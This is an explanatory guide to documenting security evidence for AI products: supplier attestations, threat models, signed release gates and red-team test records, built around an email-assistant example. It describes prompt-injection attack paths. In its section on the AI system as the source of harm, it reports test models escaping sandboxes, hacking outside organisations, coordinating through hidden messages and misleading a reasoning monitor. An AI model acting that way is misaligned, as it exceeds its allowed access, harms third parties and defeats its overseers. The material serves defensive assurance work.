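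For each sampled model, the auditor confirms that the company tested it against attacks before release. The auditor also inspects the threat model, vulnerability scans, repair tickets, proof of patches, and reports from security tools. The Cloud Security Alliance also tells auditors to verify that the company signs model weights, validates them before deployment, and retests models after fixing them. Nearly all of this evidence consists of raw records from the engineers' own systems.

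NIST gives federal buyers the opposite advice. Its 2022 guidance divides artifacts into two levels. Low-level artifacts come out of the development work itself, and NIST's examples include threat models, log entries, scan reports and test results. High-level artifacts summarise the practices, as in a public document that describes a producer's methods and procedures. Agencies that want artifacts should request the high-level ones, and NIST gives three reasons:

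- A low-level artifact is a snapshot of one small part of the work, while a summary can show how the producer develops software overall.
- Low-level artifacts take considerable expertise to interpret, and the recipient should get information in a form it can use.
- They often contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, so the agency ends up with more sensitive material to protect.

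The concern about sensitive material is, if anything, stronger for AI. An attacker could use a complete record of the injections that worked against the email assistant to attack every firm that uses it. Most buyers also lack the expertise to evaluate such a record. A firm with forty employees has nobody who can read 200 attack transcripts and judge whether the attacks were any good.

The snapshot argument is weaker, because two suppliers can follow the same red-teaming procedure and get very different results. NIST's example of a high-level artifact describes methods but not results, so a buyer who followed the advice literally could not tell an assistant that resists attacks well from one that doesn't.

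A sensible compromise is to ask for a summary that includes the results, with a reference to the raw record behind each figure. NIST's advice supports including these references. It says the producer should be able to trace every practice in the summary to the low-level artifacts, so the raw records have to exist even if the buyer never sees them.

NIST's *Software Security in Supply Chains* also accepts that its minimum will sometimes be too little. It lists cases that may call for more, such as suppliers that perform mission-critical functions, need access to classified or controlled information, or have no realistic competitor. Agencies should then consider site visits, outside assessment, more frequent monitoring and lower-level artifacts, though NIST warns that greater visibility may raise the price. An email assistant that reads a defence department's mail would call for this extra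 evidence, unlike one that handles a furniture shop's delivery queries.

NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance disagree less than they seem to, because NIST was writing for procurement staff and the Cloud Security Alliance for auditors with the time and training to read raw records. Someone competent needs to read those records, but it doesn't have to be the buyer.

### Tying the evidence to the running system

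Security evidence is useful only if it describes the right system, and with a hosted model it is hard to tell which system the evidence describes. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a security claim "bound" if a later reader can reliably recover the exact configuration it was about. An unbound claim may have been true of the system the testers attacked, but nobody can establish whether customers are using that system now.

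A public model name is usually not enough to identify which version of a model a claim covers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, users found it had become excessively agreeable, and the company reversed the update within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so a researcher who had tested the model a week earlier could not tell from the name whether the findings still applied.

Ristea and Mavroudis measured how stable OpenAI's model names are. Between March and May 2026, they collected 69,600 responses from OpenAI's interface under six model names, including four dated snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that researchers commonly treat as fixed. They kept the prompt, account and settings constant, and recorded the code OpenAI returned with each response to identify the configuration behind it. The most stable name, a GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, the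 most common of which accounted for only 18.8% of its responses. The undated GPT-4.1 name returned 223 different codes.

The model itself may not have changed 223 times, since a new code could reflect different hardware or serving software with no effect on security. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers, so an outsider has no way to know what changed. OpenAI's documentation now marks the code as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

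The supplier of the email assistant can at least hash the parts it controls, which are the standing instructions, the list of tools, the permissions and the filter settings, and record the hashes in both the test record and the release record. For a rented model, it can record the dated name and regularly rerun a small set of tests. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a more systematic version, in which an outsider probes the model and compares its behaviour with a stored profile. This can detect accidental changes, but a provider that recognises the probes could tune a new model to pass them. Hardware attestation would be stronger, though it needs the provider's cooperation.

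#### Signed records and a release gate

A provenance record lists the code, data and tools used to make a piece of software or a model, and when it was made. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks these records before a company admits a model or component into its training or live systems.

The producer makes two sets of claims. Training claims cover the data versions, code, software environment and settings that went into the model. Release claims cover the file format, any embedded code, scan results, a summary of evaluations and the permissions that the model needs. The producer signs the claims and binds them to a hash of the exact file, so that nobody can pass them off as describing a different one. The gate then does the following:

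1. It checks the format and enforces safe loading, because some model files can run code as soon as a computer opens them.
2. It verifies the signatures and provenance records, if there are any.
3. It scans the file and its packages for malicious code.
4. For high-risk files, it can also take signals from tools that watch the file run, such as an unexpected network connection.

The gate allows, blocks or quarantines the file, and records why. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and comes in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. If a trial run in an isolated environment then shows suspicious behaviour, the gate blocks it. The email assistant's supplier could likewise refuse to ship any version whose hash does not match a test record.

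*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a position paper with no experimental results. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how many steps of known attacks the gate's rules would catch, how much delay the gate adds, and whether its records are good enough for people to act on. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless files, which may determine whether anyone keeps the gate switched on. They acknowledge that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off.

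A valid signature shows which key signed a record and that nobody has altered the record since, but it doesn't show that the record is good evidence.

Even proof of origin fails if an attacker gets into the signing process. On 11 May 2026 attackers compromised 84 package files on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and the infection spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral. SLSA (2026), a project that sets levels for build security, explains that the attackers took a legitimate token from a build machine's memory and used it to sign their malicious packages, which produced cryptographically valid attestations. The build platform had not met the isolation requirements of SLSA's Level 3, although several reports credited the packages with that level.

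A checker also has to compare the signed contents with the expected values. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a test in which researchers changed the recorded measurement of a model to simulate a model swap. The signature remained valid, and only a comparison with the reference values revealed the change. The researchers used a stand-in value instead of measuring a real model file, so the test demonstrates the logic of the check more than its reliability in practice.

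Test results are often unsigned. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the evaluation services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI cryptographically signed its results. A supplier can sign an exported report itself, which would protect against later changes by anyone else, but not against the supplier editing the report before signing it.

### When the evidence expires

An attestation should say which events void its evidence, because a supplier that decides case by case will be tempted to call every change minor. At least four should count:

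- **A new model version.** This voids the test results for the model's behaviour, even if the developer describes the new version as safer. Booth and colleagues recommend retesting whenever developers retrain a model or add new data sources.
- **New tools.** If the email assistant gains access to a calendar, strangers can reach it through meeting invitations. The threat model has no entry for that route and the red team never tried it.
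- **New permissions.** The same successful injection does far more damage once the assistant can send attachments without approval. The old attack success rate may still be accurate, but the old estimate of residual risk is not.
- **A serious incident.** A real attack that succeeds is evidence against the claim that it defeated. The supplier should suspend that claim until it has found the cause, fixed it and repeated the tests.

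The Cloud Security Alliance similarly expects audits after updates, retraining or a change in how customers use the model, and new checks of the security baseline after significant updates. It also expects an independent assessment at least once a year. Yearly assessments are useful even for a product that hasn't changed, because attackers develop new methods.

An AI product can change every week, so a strict rule would leave it permanently without valid evidence unless retesting were quick. Automation is the best answer. Chung and Badhe have the auditor replay the same planted emails and documents after each change to the model, its retrieval system, its policies or its feature settings, and they treat a material change that nobody reviewed as a failure. A replay of fixed attacks can run overnight and is probably enough for a reworded instruction. It won't find new kinds of attack, so people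 still need to attack the system afresh when it gets a new model or tool.

Customers can enforce expiry more easily if they control when updates arrive. NIST's December 2025 draft revision of the SSDF added a practice on reliable updates, under which customers should preferably have this control. A firm could then stay on version 3.2 until it had seen the evidence for 3.3. If the supplier rents its model, however, the model's developer may change something that both versions depend on.

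### An evidence pack for the email assistant

The supplier's original attestation had nothing attached. Suppose the supplier rents its model from a frontier developer and rewrites the attestation as six claims, each with a record and a named owner who can answer questions about it. The supplier still signs on 1 October 2026.

| Claim | Record | Date | Owner | Gap if the record is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
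| We threat-modelled version 3.2, including email from strangers | Threat model with its revision history | 2 September 2026 | Head of product security | The firm cannot tell whether anyone considered hidden instructions |
| The assistant cannot open the payroll folder | Export of the firm's live permission settings; log of refused requests | 30 September, then weekly | Platform lead | A policy may forbid access that the settings still allow |
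| We attacked version 3.2 with sending switched on, and 4 of 200 attempts succeeded | Test record, with the attacks and settings used | 14–18 September | Red team lead | "Hardened" could describe a product that fails most attacks |
| We hold no copy of the weights; the model's developer protects them | Contract that names the responsible party; the developer's own security statement | March 2026; July 2026 | Procurement manager | The supplier is vouching for security that it cannot see |
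| Customers are running the version we tested | Signed release record with hashes and the model's dated name; daily comparison with the live system | 11 September, then daily | Release manager | The test results may describe a different product |
| We fix serious reported flaws within 14 days | Tickets that show the report, the fix and the retest | July–September 2026 | Head of incident response | The reporting address may go to an inbox that nobody reads |

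The release record is older than the test record because the supplier froze the build before attacking it. If the test record were older, the firm should ask what changed between the test and the release.

The permission settings and repeated comparisons show that someone put controls in place and maintained them. The evidence on weights is much weaker because the contract shows only who is responsible, and the developer's statement may only describe its policy, which is evidence of design. The supplier can't strengthen this evidence by itself, but it can avoid claiming more than it knows.

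The record of reported flaws could also be empty because nobody reported a serious flaw that quarter. The supplier could then run a drill, in which a staff member sends in a realistic report and the team handles it as if it were genuine. A drill is weaker evidence than a real case, but it would at least show that somebody reads incoming reports.

The supplier should have its systems generate as many of these records as possible automatically. A NIST demonstration project warns that manual, ad hoc evidence can lead to inconsistencies. Automatic export also makes it harder for an employee to alter or remove unfavorable records before the customer sees them.

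In November the supplier releases version 3.3, which can read and accept calendar invitations. The threat model, test results and release record are then out of date, and the firm needs a new export of the permission settings because the assistant can now access the calendar. The evidence on weights is still valid if the model is the same, and so are the tickets. If the supplier sends only a note saying that its attestation "continues to apply", the firm can leave the calendar tool switched off until it receives the new test record.

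## How is a threat model for an AI system documented?

A threat model has no fixed format and may be a diagram, a spreadsheet or a long document. Each entry, like each practice in an attestation, should be specific enough to disprove. The parts usually come in a set order because each relies on the one before. For example, a team has to decide what the system includes before it can list the ways into it.

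### The parts of the document

The document starts with the system boundary and the data flows, normally drawn as a diagram of the components and what passes between them. The email assistant's diagram would show the firm's mail server, the supplier's standing instructions, the search index over the firm's files, the content filter, the sending tool, the logs, and the rented model, which runs on another company's machines. A reviewer can compare the diagram with the live network settings, and a connection that appears only in the settings means one of the two is wrong.

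Threat model diagrams tend to show the model and leave out the components around it. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, divides an AI system into data, model, application and infrastructure, and covers several parts that are easy to overlook. If a supplier stores several customers' documents in one search database, an attacker who compromises it might get one customer's files through another's account. Filters also have their own software dependencies and updates, and an attacker who took over a filter could switch it off for chosen users without the people monitoring it seeing anything unusual.

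The boundary should also include everyone who can reach the model. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. A diagram of only the customers' route to the model would not have shown this gap.

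The threat model then lists the assets, which are whatever an attacker would want to steal, damage or use. An entry such as "customer data" is too vague to check, but a reviewer can compare "the payroll folder, which three named accounts can open" with the file server's permission list. Assets can also include actions the system can take. The assistant's ability to send email in the firm's name would be valuable to a fraudster even if the assistant could not open any confidential files.

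For each attacker, the document should state what they want, what access they already have, and how much time, money and skill they have. Anthropic did part of this in 2025 when it described its protection of model weights as a defence against "non-state threat actors". Readers can tell from this wording that the company was not claiming to stop a foreign intelligence service, which would have been unclear if it had written "malicious actors".

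An entry point is any place where an attacker can put something into the system. In ordinary software, these are mostly login pages, file uploads and programming interfaces. In the assistant, every piece of text the model reads is also an entry point, including the body of an email, its attachments and old documents in the search index. The reviewer can get the list of input sources from the assistant's configuration and check that each one appears in the threat model.

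An attack path connects an attacker to an asset through an entry point, one step at a time. For example, a stranger sends an invoice query with a hidden instruction, the assistant searches the firm's files for salaries, and it puts what it finds in the reply. This description is specific enough for a tester to try right away, whereas "prompt injection" only names a type of attack.

The team then writes each control next to the step it interrupts, with the name of the person who runs the control and a reference to the test that shows it works. This layout makes it obvious when a path has only one control.

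Residual risk is what can still go wrong when all the controls work, and the threat model should describe it as an event. A rating such as "low" helps only if the document defines the scale and keeps the older ratings, because a change in the rating can matter more than the rating itself. The Next Web reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate from very low to low for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions.

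Suppliers also inherit residual risk from the models they rent. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* states that the model, like many of its peers, is susceptible to prompt injection when it works as an agent, and to adaptive jailbreaks, which attackers adjust to the defences they face. If the email assistant ran on Muse Spark, its supplier would need to include both weaknesses in its own threat model.

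Assumptions are what the team treats as true without testing, such as "the model's developer keeps the weights safe". Each needs an owner and a way to detect that it has failed. Booth and colleagues ask organisations to document the parts of a model that their secure development practices do not cover, and those gaps belong among the assumptions.

Finally, a named person accepts the residual risk, on a stated date and for a limited period. That person should be able to spend money or delay the release, since an engineer who can do neither has little choice but to accept. The reviewer can check whether the signature was a formality by asking the person what risk they accepted.

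### What AI adds to ordinary threat modelling

Programmers of ordinary software try to keep instructions separate from data. Booth and colleagues describe how AI systems blur that boundary, partly because people operate them in plain language. Anyone who can email an AI assistant can therefore try to give it orders. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that these attacks use the system's intended functions and don't necessarily require hacking expertise. A team that ranked attackers by technical skill alone would put a stranger emailing about an invoice near the bottom, though this may be the most common kind of attacker.

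Some attacks happen long before the supplier is involved. An attacker can put text on web pages and wait for a developer's crawler to collect it as training data, perhaps planting a backdoor. An attacker can also train an existing model further on poisoned data and pass it on, or alter a model's weights in storage. Booth and colleagues warn that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly. The threat model should therefore list the models and datasets that nobody could inspect.

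A jailbreak may come from a legitimate user with a valid password, whom login controls would not stop. The theft of model weights is harder to reverse than most other thefts of credentials or code, because a supplier can change a stolen password but cannot recall a copied model.

The harm an attack can do depends on the system's permissions. A hidden instruction that would only cause a model without tools to give a bad answer may cause an agent to delete a file. The threat model should list every action the agent can take and mark the ones that need a person's approval. This list may be the most useful page in the document, because removing a permission also removes the attack paths that depend on it.

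### Public catalogues of attacks

A supplier can start its list of possible attacks from the catalogues that NIST, MITRE and OWASP publish, which are useful at different points in the work.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the best source for vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative models, it distinguishes supply chain attacks, direct prompting attacks by a user, and indirect prompt injection through material the model reads. The email assistant's supplier needs the distinction between direct and indirect attacks because an attack typed by an employee and one contained in a stranger's email require different controls.

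MITRE ATLAS, run by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, is more useful for writing attack paths. It groups techniques under tactics, such as gaining initial access or getting data out, and includes case studies. Each technique has a fixed code, such as AML.T0051 for prompt injection. If the threat model and the red team's log use the same codes, a reviewer can see which attack paths the red team didn't try. MITRE updates the catalogue often, so the threat model should note the version used.

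OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes short lists of risks that are good for catching omissions. Its 2025 top ten for applications built on language models puts prompt injection first and includes "excessive agency", which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. In December 2025 OWASP published another top ten for agents, whose risks include hijacked goals, misused tools and rogue agents. A small supplier could work through both lists in an afternoon.

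The catalogues are also easy to misuse. A supplier can paste in OWASP's ten headings and write "mitigated" beside each in about ten minutes. The result would look thorough but omit this firm's payroll folder and the people who might want it, because none of the catalogues covers them.

### RAND's scale for attackers

The description of attackers is often the vaguest part of a threat model. The closest thing to a common scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. It identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights and sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity (OC). It also defines five security levels (SL), each describing a system that can probably stop attackers in the matching category.

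| Attacker category | Typical attacker | Rough resources for one operation | Level that would probably stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
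| OC4 | Leading state hacking group on a standard operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The scale makes a claim such as "we meet SL3" specific enough that an expert can look at the defences and argue that ten professionals with a million dollars would get through. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's levels to recommend how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's term "non-state threat actors" corresponds roughly to RAND's first three categories of attacker. A company that signs the EU code could use these categories to name the attackers in its security goal.

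The security levels cover only the theft of weights. A company could reach SL4 and still offer a model that follows any instruction hidden in an email. The email assistant's supplier holds no weights, so the levels don't apply to it, but it can still use the attacker categories. It might state that it defends customers' files against OC1 and OC2 attackers, expects to slow down OC3 attackers, and makes no claim about stronger ones.

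### When the AI system is the source of harm

A threat model can cover every outside attacker and still omit the AI system as a possible attacker. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, although nobody had told the models to target those organisations.

The most serious case was at OpenAI. In July, the company was measuring its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, with the usual cyber safeguards deliberately switched off (OpenAI, 2026). The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in supporting software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the models compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI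 detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July.

OpenAI had considered the models a risk and designed controls to limit their outbound connections and record the destinations. The company says this design reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. What followed did not fit that understanding, as models in separate test runs began to cooperate by leaving messages for one another in a shared service. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks the models discussed in their messages.

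OpenAI also missed a warning. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to the same kind of evaluation and found the messages. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. They might have advised differently if a threat model had listed "our own model attacks our network" as a path, with instructions for responding to the first signs.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and neither Anthropic nor the outside company running the tests had noticed. In one incident, a model published malicious software that ran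 on 15 real systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not detected anything.

Anthropic explains in the same post that its old approach failed because it overlooked threats that start inside a test environment and might get out. A team that starts from its assets and asks who might break in to take them would reasonably consider an environment containing only fictional companies low-risk, because it holds nothing worth stealing. Anthropic concluded that "we need to change how we model such threats".

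Anthropic first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. In a later assessment, it added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and revised this view, finding that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. In a simulation based on these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A supplier therefore shouldn't list "the model will realise that it has gone too far" as a control.

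Meta's case came from the same weakness in a shared supplier. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes a statement of 5 August in which Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing firm, for giving a model internet access. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Irregular attributed the breach to the same test environment problem that had affected Anthropic. OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident with Irregular the day before, separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. All three developers had relied on Irregular's settings, so each of their threat models should have included an assumption about those settings.

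The disclosures have already affected policy. Infosecurity Magazine links them to the White House accord's wording on models that hack into systems in unintended ways.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic added its own models hacking out of its systems to the threats it considers, alongside the theft of model weights. The company admits that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, to have the model try to escape under close human supervision, and to confirm that each task can be solved.

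Several layers of control help only if they fail for different reasons. Anthropic found in tests that its new monitors, which review a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident with Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and this reasoning misled the monitor. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. The threat model should list what each control depends on, and no control should depend on the AI model's own account of events.

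These results don't predict how office software will behave, because the models were told to hack something and had no production safeguards. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the prompt and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The email assistant's supplier can reasonably rate the risk as small, but it should write the path down and test it.

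OpenAI's findings also make RAND's scale harder to apply, because it measures attackers partly by how many people they have. OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or is limited by how much a few people can attend to at once. If one person with AI agents can do the work of ten professionals, an attacker with an OC2 budget may belong in OC3. A threat model that uses RAND's categories should state how much AI help it assumes attackers have.

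### The email assistant's threat model

The supplier's threat model for version 3.2 could set out its five main attack paths like this:

| Attack path | Control | Test of the control | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger hides an instruction in an email, and the assistant puts confidential material in its reply | The assistant cannot open payroll; an employee approves every attachment that leaves the firm | Red team sends hidden instructions with sending switched on, and tries to get material from every folder | Text from less sensitive files can still leave in the body of a reply, which nobody approves |
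| An employee finds a wording that makes the assistant draft a scam email | A filter checks drafts; logs link each request to an employee | Testers with ordinary employee accounts try to get scam drafts, and change their wording after each refusal | Some new wordings will get past the filter |
| A criminal steals a supplier administrator's password and widens the assistant's permissions | Second login factor; two people approve each change of permissions | A tester who knows an administrator's password tries to change a permission | Two administrators could collude, or lose control of their accounts together |
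| Someone tampers with the rented model, or its developer replaces it | Dated model name; contract duty to give notice; daily rerun of fixed tests | Supplier puts a different model into a test copy and sees whether the daily run raises an alarm | A backdoor with a rare trigger would pass the daily tests |
| The assistant cannot finish a task and uses access that nobody meant it to have, such as a password in an old email | The network blocks all connections except those the assistant needs; a monitor stops the task if it tries another | In a sealed copy, testers set impossible tasks and leave a fake password where the assistant will find it | The assistant can still do harm through the email it is allowed to send |

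The stranger's email is the most likely of these to cause trouble, because it is free to send and anyone can try it. The supplier could reduce the remaining risk by having an employee approve every reply, but that might defeat the firm's purpose in buying the system. A named person should make and sign this kind of decision. Here that would be the chief technology officer, who also signs the attestation.

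The supplier has no copy of the weights to lose, so their theft is covered among the assumptions rather than in the table, as "the model's developer protects the weights and will tell us if someone steals them". Another assumption is that the firm has set its own file permissions correctly. The weakest assumption is that employees read the attachments they approve. Someone who approves forty a day may well stop reading them, and the firm could test this by including an obviously wrong one.

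### Faults a reviewer should look for

To find a missing attacker, the reviewer can list everyone who can change a setting or write something the model reads, then check whether the document includes each one. Employees, contractors and outside testers are easy to leave out because they are on the supplier's side. The list should also include the system itself.

Unstated assumptions are harder to find. One method is to ask what would make each control useless. For example, requiring approval for attachments is useless if the assistant can paste the same text into a reply, and so is a sealed test environment if someone left a connection open, as happened with Irregular's.

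A threat model should list an untested control among its assumptions, even though the control may work. The reviewer should ask for the date and result of each control's last test. OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously use their own red-team agents to try to break the protections they rely on, because small, unrelated changes can combine to create a gap.

Finally, the reviewer should compare the threat model's date with the release history. The supplier dated its threat model 2 September and froze version 3.2 nine days later, so the reviewer should ask what changed in between. The reviewer should also ask why nobody added the red team's 4 successful attacks to the residual risk before the chief technology officer signed the attestation. If the supplier offers the same document with version 3.3 in November, the reviewer will be able to tell from the date alone that it does not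 cover the calendar tool.

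## How are hardening test results documented?

Each control in the email assistant's threat model has a test, and every test should produce a result that an outsider could check or repeat. How much the supplier has to record depends on what it hardened. A firewall setting stays right or wrong until somebody changes it, but a model that ignores a hidden instruction once may follow the same instruction later, so the supplier has to count and describe the attempts.

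### Infrastructure

A configuration baseline is a list of the settings every machine should have, such as closed network ports, encrypted disks and a second login factor for administrators. A tool compares the live machines with the list and records each difference. A result such as "198 of 200 servers match" is good evidence only if those 200 are all the servers the supplier has. This is one reason to start with a central inventory of data, models and systems, as *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande) recommends. The paper, which describes Google's methods, also warns that the tools companies build in-house to prepare training data often lack robust security. Such tools are easy to leave off an inventory because customers never see them. If the supplier accepts a difference from the baseline, the record should state who accepted it and when the exception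 ends.

In a penetration test, testers try to break into the supplier's infrastructure as an attacker would. Their report should state where they started, how far they got and what the supplier put off limits. A tester who starts with an employee's laptop will usually get further than one who starts from the open internet, so the same company can get a good or a bad report depending on the starting point. Google's red teams also test whether the company's defenders notice the attack. A buyer can likewise ask when the testers broke in and when somebody raised the alarm.

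A patch record shows, for each known flaw, when the supplier learned of it, when it fixed the last affected machine, and when someone checked the fix. Average delays are misleading because a supplier that takes five days on average may have left one server exposed for three months, and an attacker needs only one exposed server. The buyer should therefore ask for the longest delay and the number of flaws still open.

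The supplier should export the list of accounts again about a week after an access review, because managers often decide to remove an account and then nobody removes it. If nobody has lost access in two years of reviews, the administrators may be very careful, or a manager may be clicking "approve" on every line.

Companies often describe infrastructure hardening without giving test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, explains what the company changed after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, tightened access to them, set up monitoring that pages staff who can stop a task, and paused any work that did not yet comply. The section on these changes doesn't give the number of tasks OpenAI paused or the result of any attempt to get past the new controls. OpenAI has good reasons not to publish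 details that would help someone attack its network, but an auditor would need those results.

### When a proof can replace a test

A penetration test covers only what the testers tried, but for some software, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input up to a stated size.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification firm, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, describes how Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes.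 Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and proved that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so nobody had to check Claude's work line by line. Where Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and proved the corrected version.

A proof that a checker can verify is about as strong as security evidence gets. One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, and a fuzz test could run for years without trying that combination. A relying party who has the proof can also run the checker again, so they depend much less on the tester's honesty.

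The proofs cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors, and running in a mathematical model of Linux. If a supplier compiles the same library for a different processor, the proofs do not cover the resulting file. A program proven never to crash can also still have logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a later search for such bugs. Anthropic found one in Caliptra that could let a chip's root of trust, the component that its other security checks rely on, run unverified firmware.

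Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult work moves to choosing the specification and its assumptions. Their company sells verification services, which gives them an interest in making this argument, but Metz makes much the same point in the New York Times article *Cyber Defence*. Somebody must first define how an application should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

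A well-written theorem makes its limits easy to find. For example, the blog kirancodes.me quotes a theorem about a compression program, which states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. The blogger also had an AI agent fuzz the verified program more than 105 million times, which was sensible because the theorem covers only that one property.

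If the email assistant's supplier uses a verified library to unpack attachments, its evidence pack should give the library's version, the hash of the compiled file, the proved property and the assumptions. The supplier could not get a similar proof that the model never obeys a stranger, because nobody has written an exact specification of what obeying a stranger means in ordinary English. But it can move some rules out of the model and into ordinary code, such as "Replies go only to addresses already in the conversation." Grzelak and colleagues recommend a filter around the model that follows fixed rules, because engineers can test such a filter separately and get the same answer every time.

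### The fields of a test record

The rest of the assistant's behaviour has to be tested with repeated attacks. Grzelak and colleagues explain that the same prompt may get different responses at different times, so a few good results provide much less assurance than they would for ordinary software. Testing a sample of inputs also can't rule out bad behaviour on a malicious input outside the sample. Readers of a test record therefore have to judge how hard the testers tried to make the assistant behave badly.

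The record should start with the exact model version and its settings. Booth and colleagues note that a model's code is easy to version, while the weights take their final form only after training, some of which is hard to trace. The test record can use the same hashes and dated model name as the release record, and should also state how much reasoning the model was allowed to do. Small differences in setup can change the results. In OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces, giving GPT-5.6 Sol a written policy on when to ask for approval cut its rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%.

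The next field records which safeguards were on during the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model that the company releases in two forms with different safeguards, so the model's name alone would not show which safeguards were on. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the filters it uses in production, which shows how well the model resists jailbreaks by itself. A customer also needs to know how well it resists them with the filters on, and the best records give both figures.

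The testers' access can affect the result as much as the product does. In Anthropic's search for logic bugs, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of 21 known bugs from the source code alone, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule each program was supposed to follow. If a red team finds few ways to attack the email assistant, the buyer should ask whether the testers had read its standing instructions. The record should also state who paid the testers, who set the scope and who could withhold the results.

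Test records should state the attack budget, meaning the number of attempts, the time and the money the attackers had, and whether the attackers could adapt. Researchers have broken many defences by putting in more effort and tailoring their attacks to the defence. OpenAI uses both a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and attackers that adjust their strategy over several messages. Half of the fixed prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to create training data, which makes it less likely that the model has learned the test. Anthropic checked for a similar problem in its bug search by asking models about the bugs without showing them any code. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs that were public by the end of 2024.

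A good success criterion lets two people score the same attempt and agree. Anthropic counted a bug as found when an input produced different results in the fixed and unfixed versions of the program. For the email assistant, the criterion could be that a marker phrase from a confidential file appears in an outgoing email. A criterion like "the assistant behaves unsafely" would let the supplier decide afterwards what counts as a success. Many testers use another AI model as the judge, but Grzelak and colleagues warn that an attack can pass through the model under test and influence the judge, so a person should rescore a sample of the attempts.

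The record gives the number of trials and the results before and after the fix. It also lists the date of the next test and the open findings, which are successful attacks that the supplier has not yet fixed.

Suppliers are reluctant to give customers a list of attacks that still work. Anthropic deals with a similar problem by publishing information in stages about the flaws it finds in other people's software. Before it tells the maintainers about a flaw, it publishes only a date and a hash of the finding. After it sends the report, it adds the status and severity, and it names the project when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn findings stay on the list and are marked as such. A similar list could show the email assistant's customers how many findings are open, how serious they are and how old, without revealing how to carry out the attacks.

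### What the numbers mean

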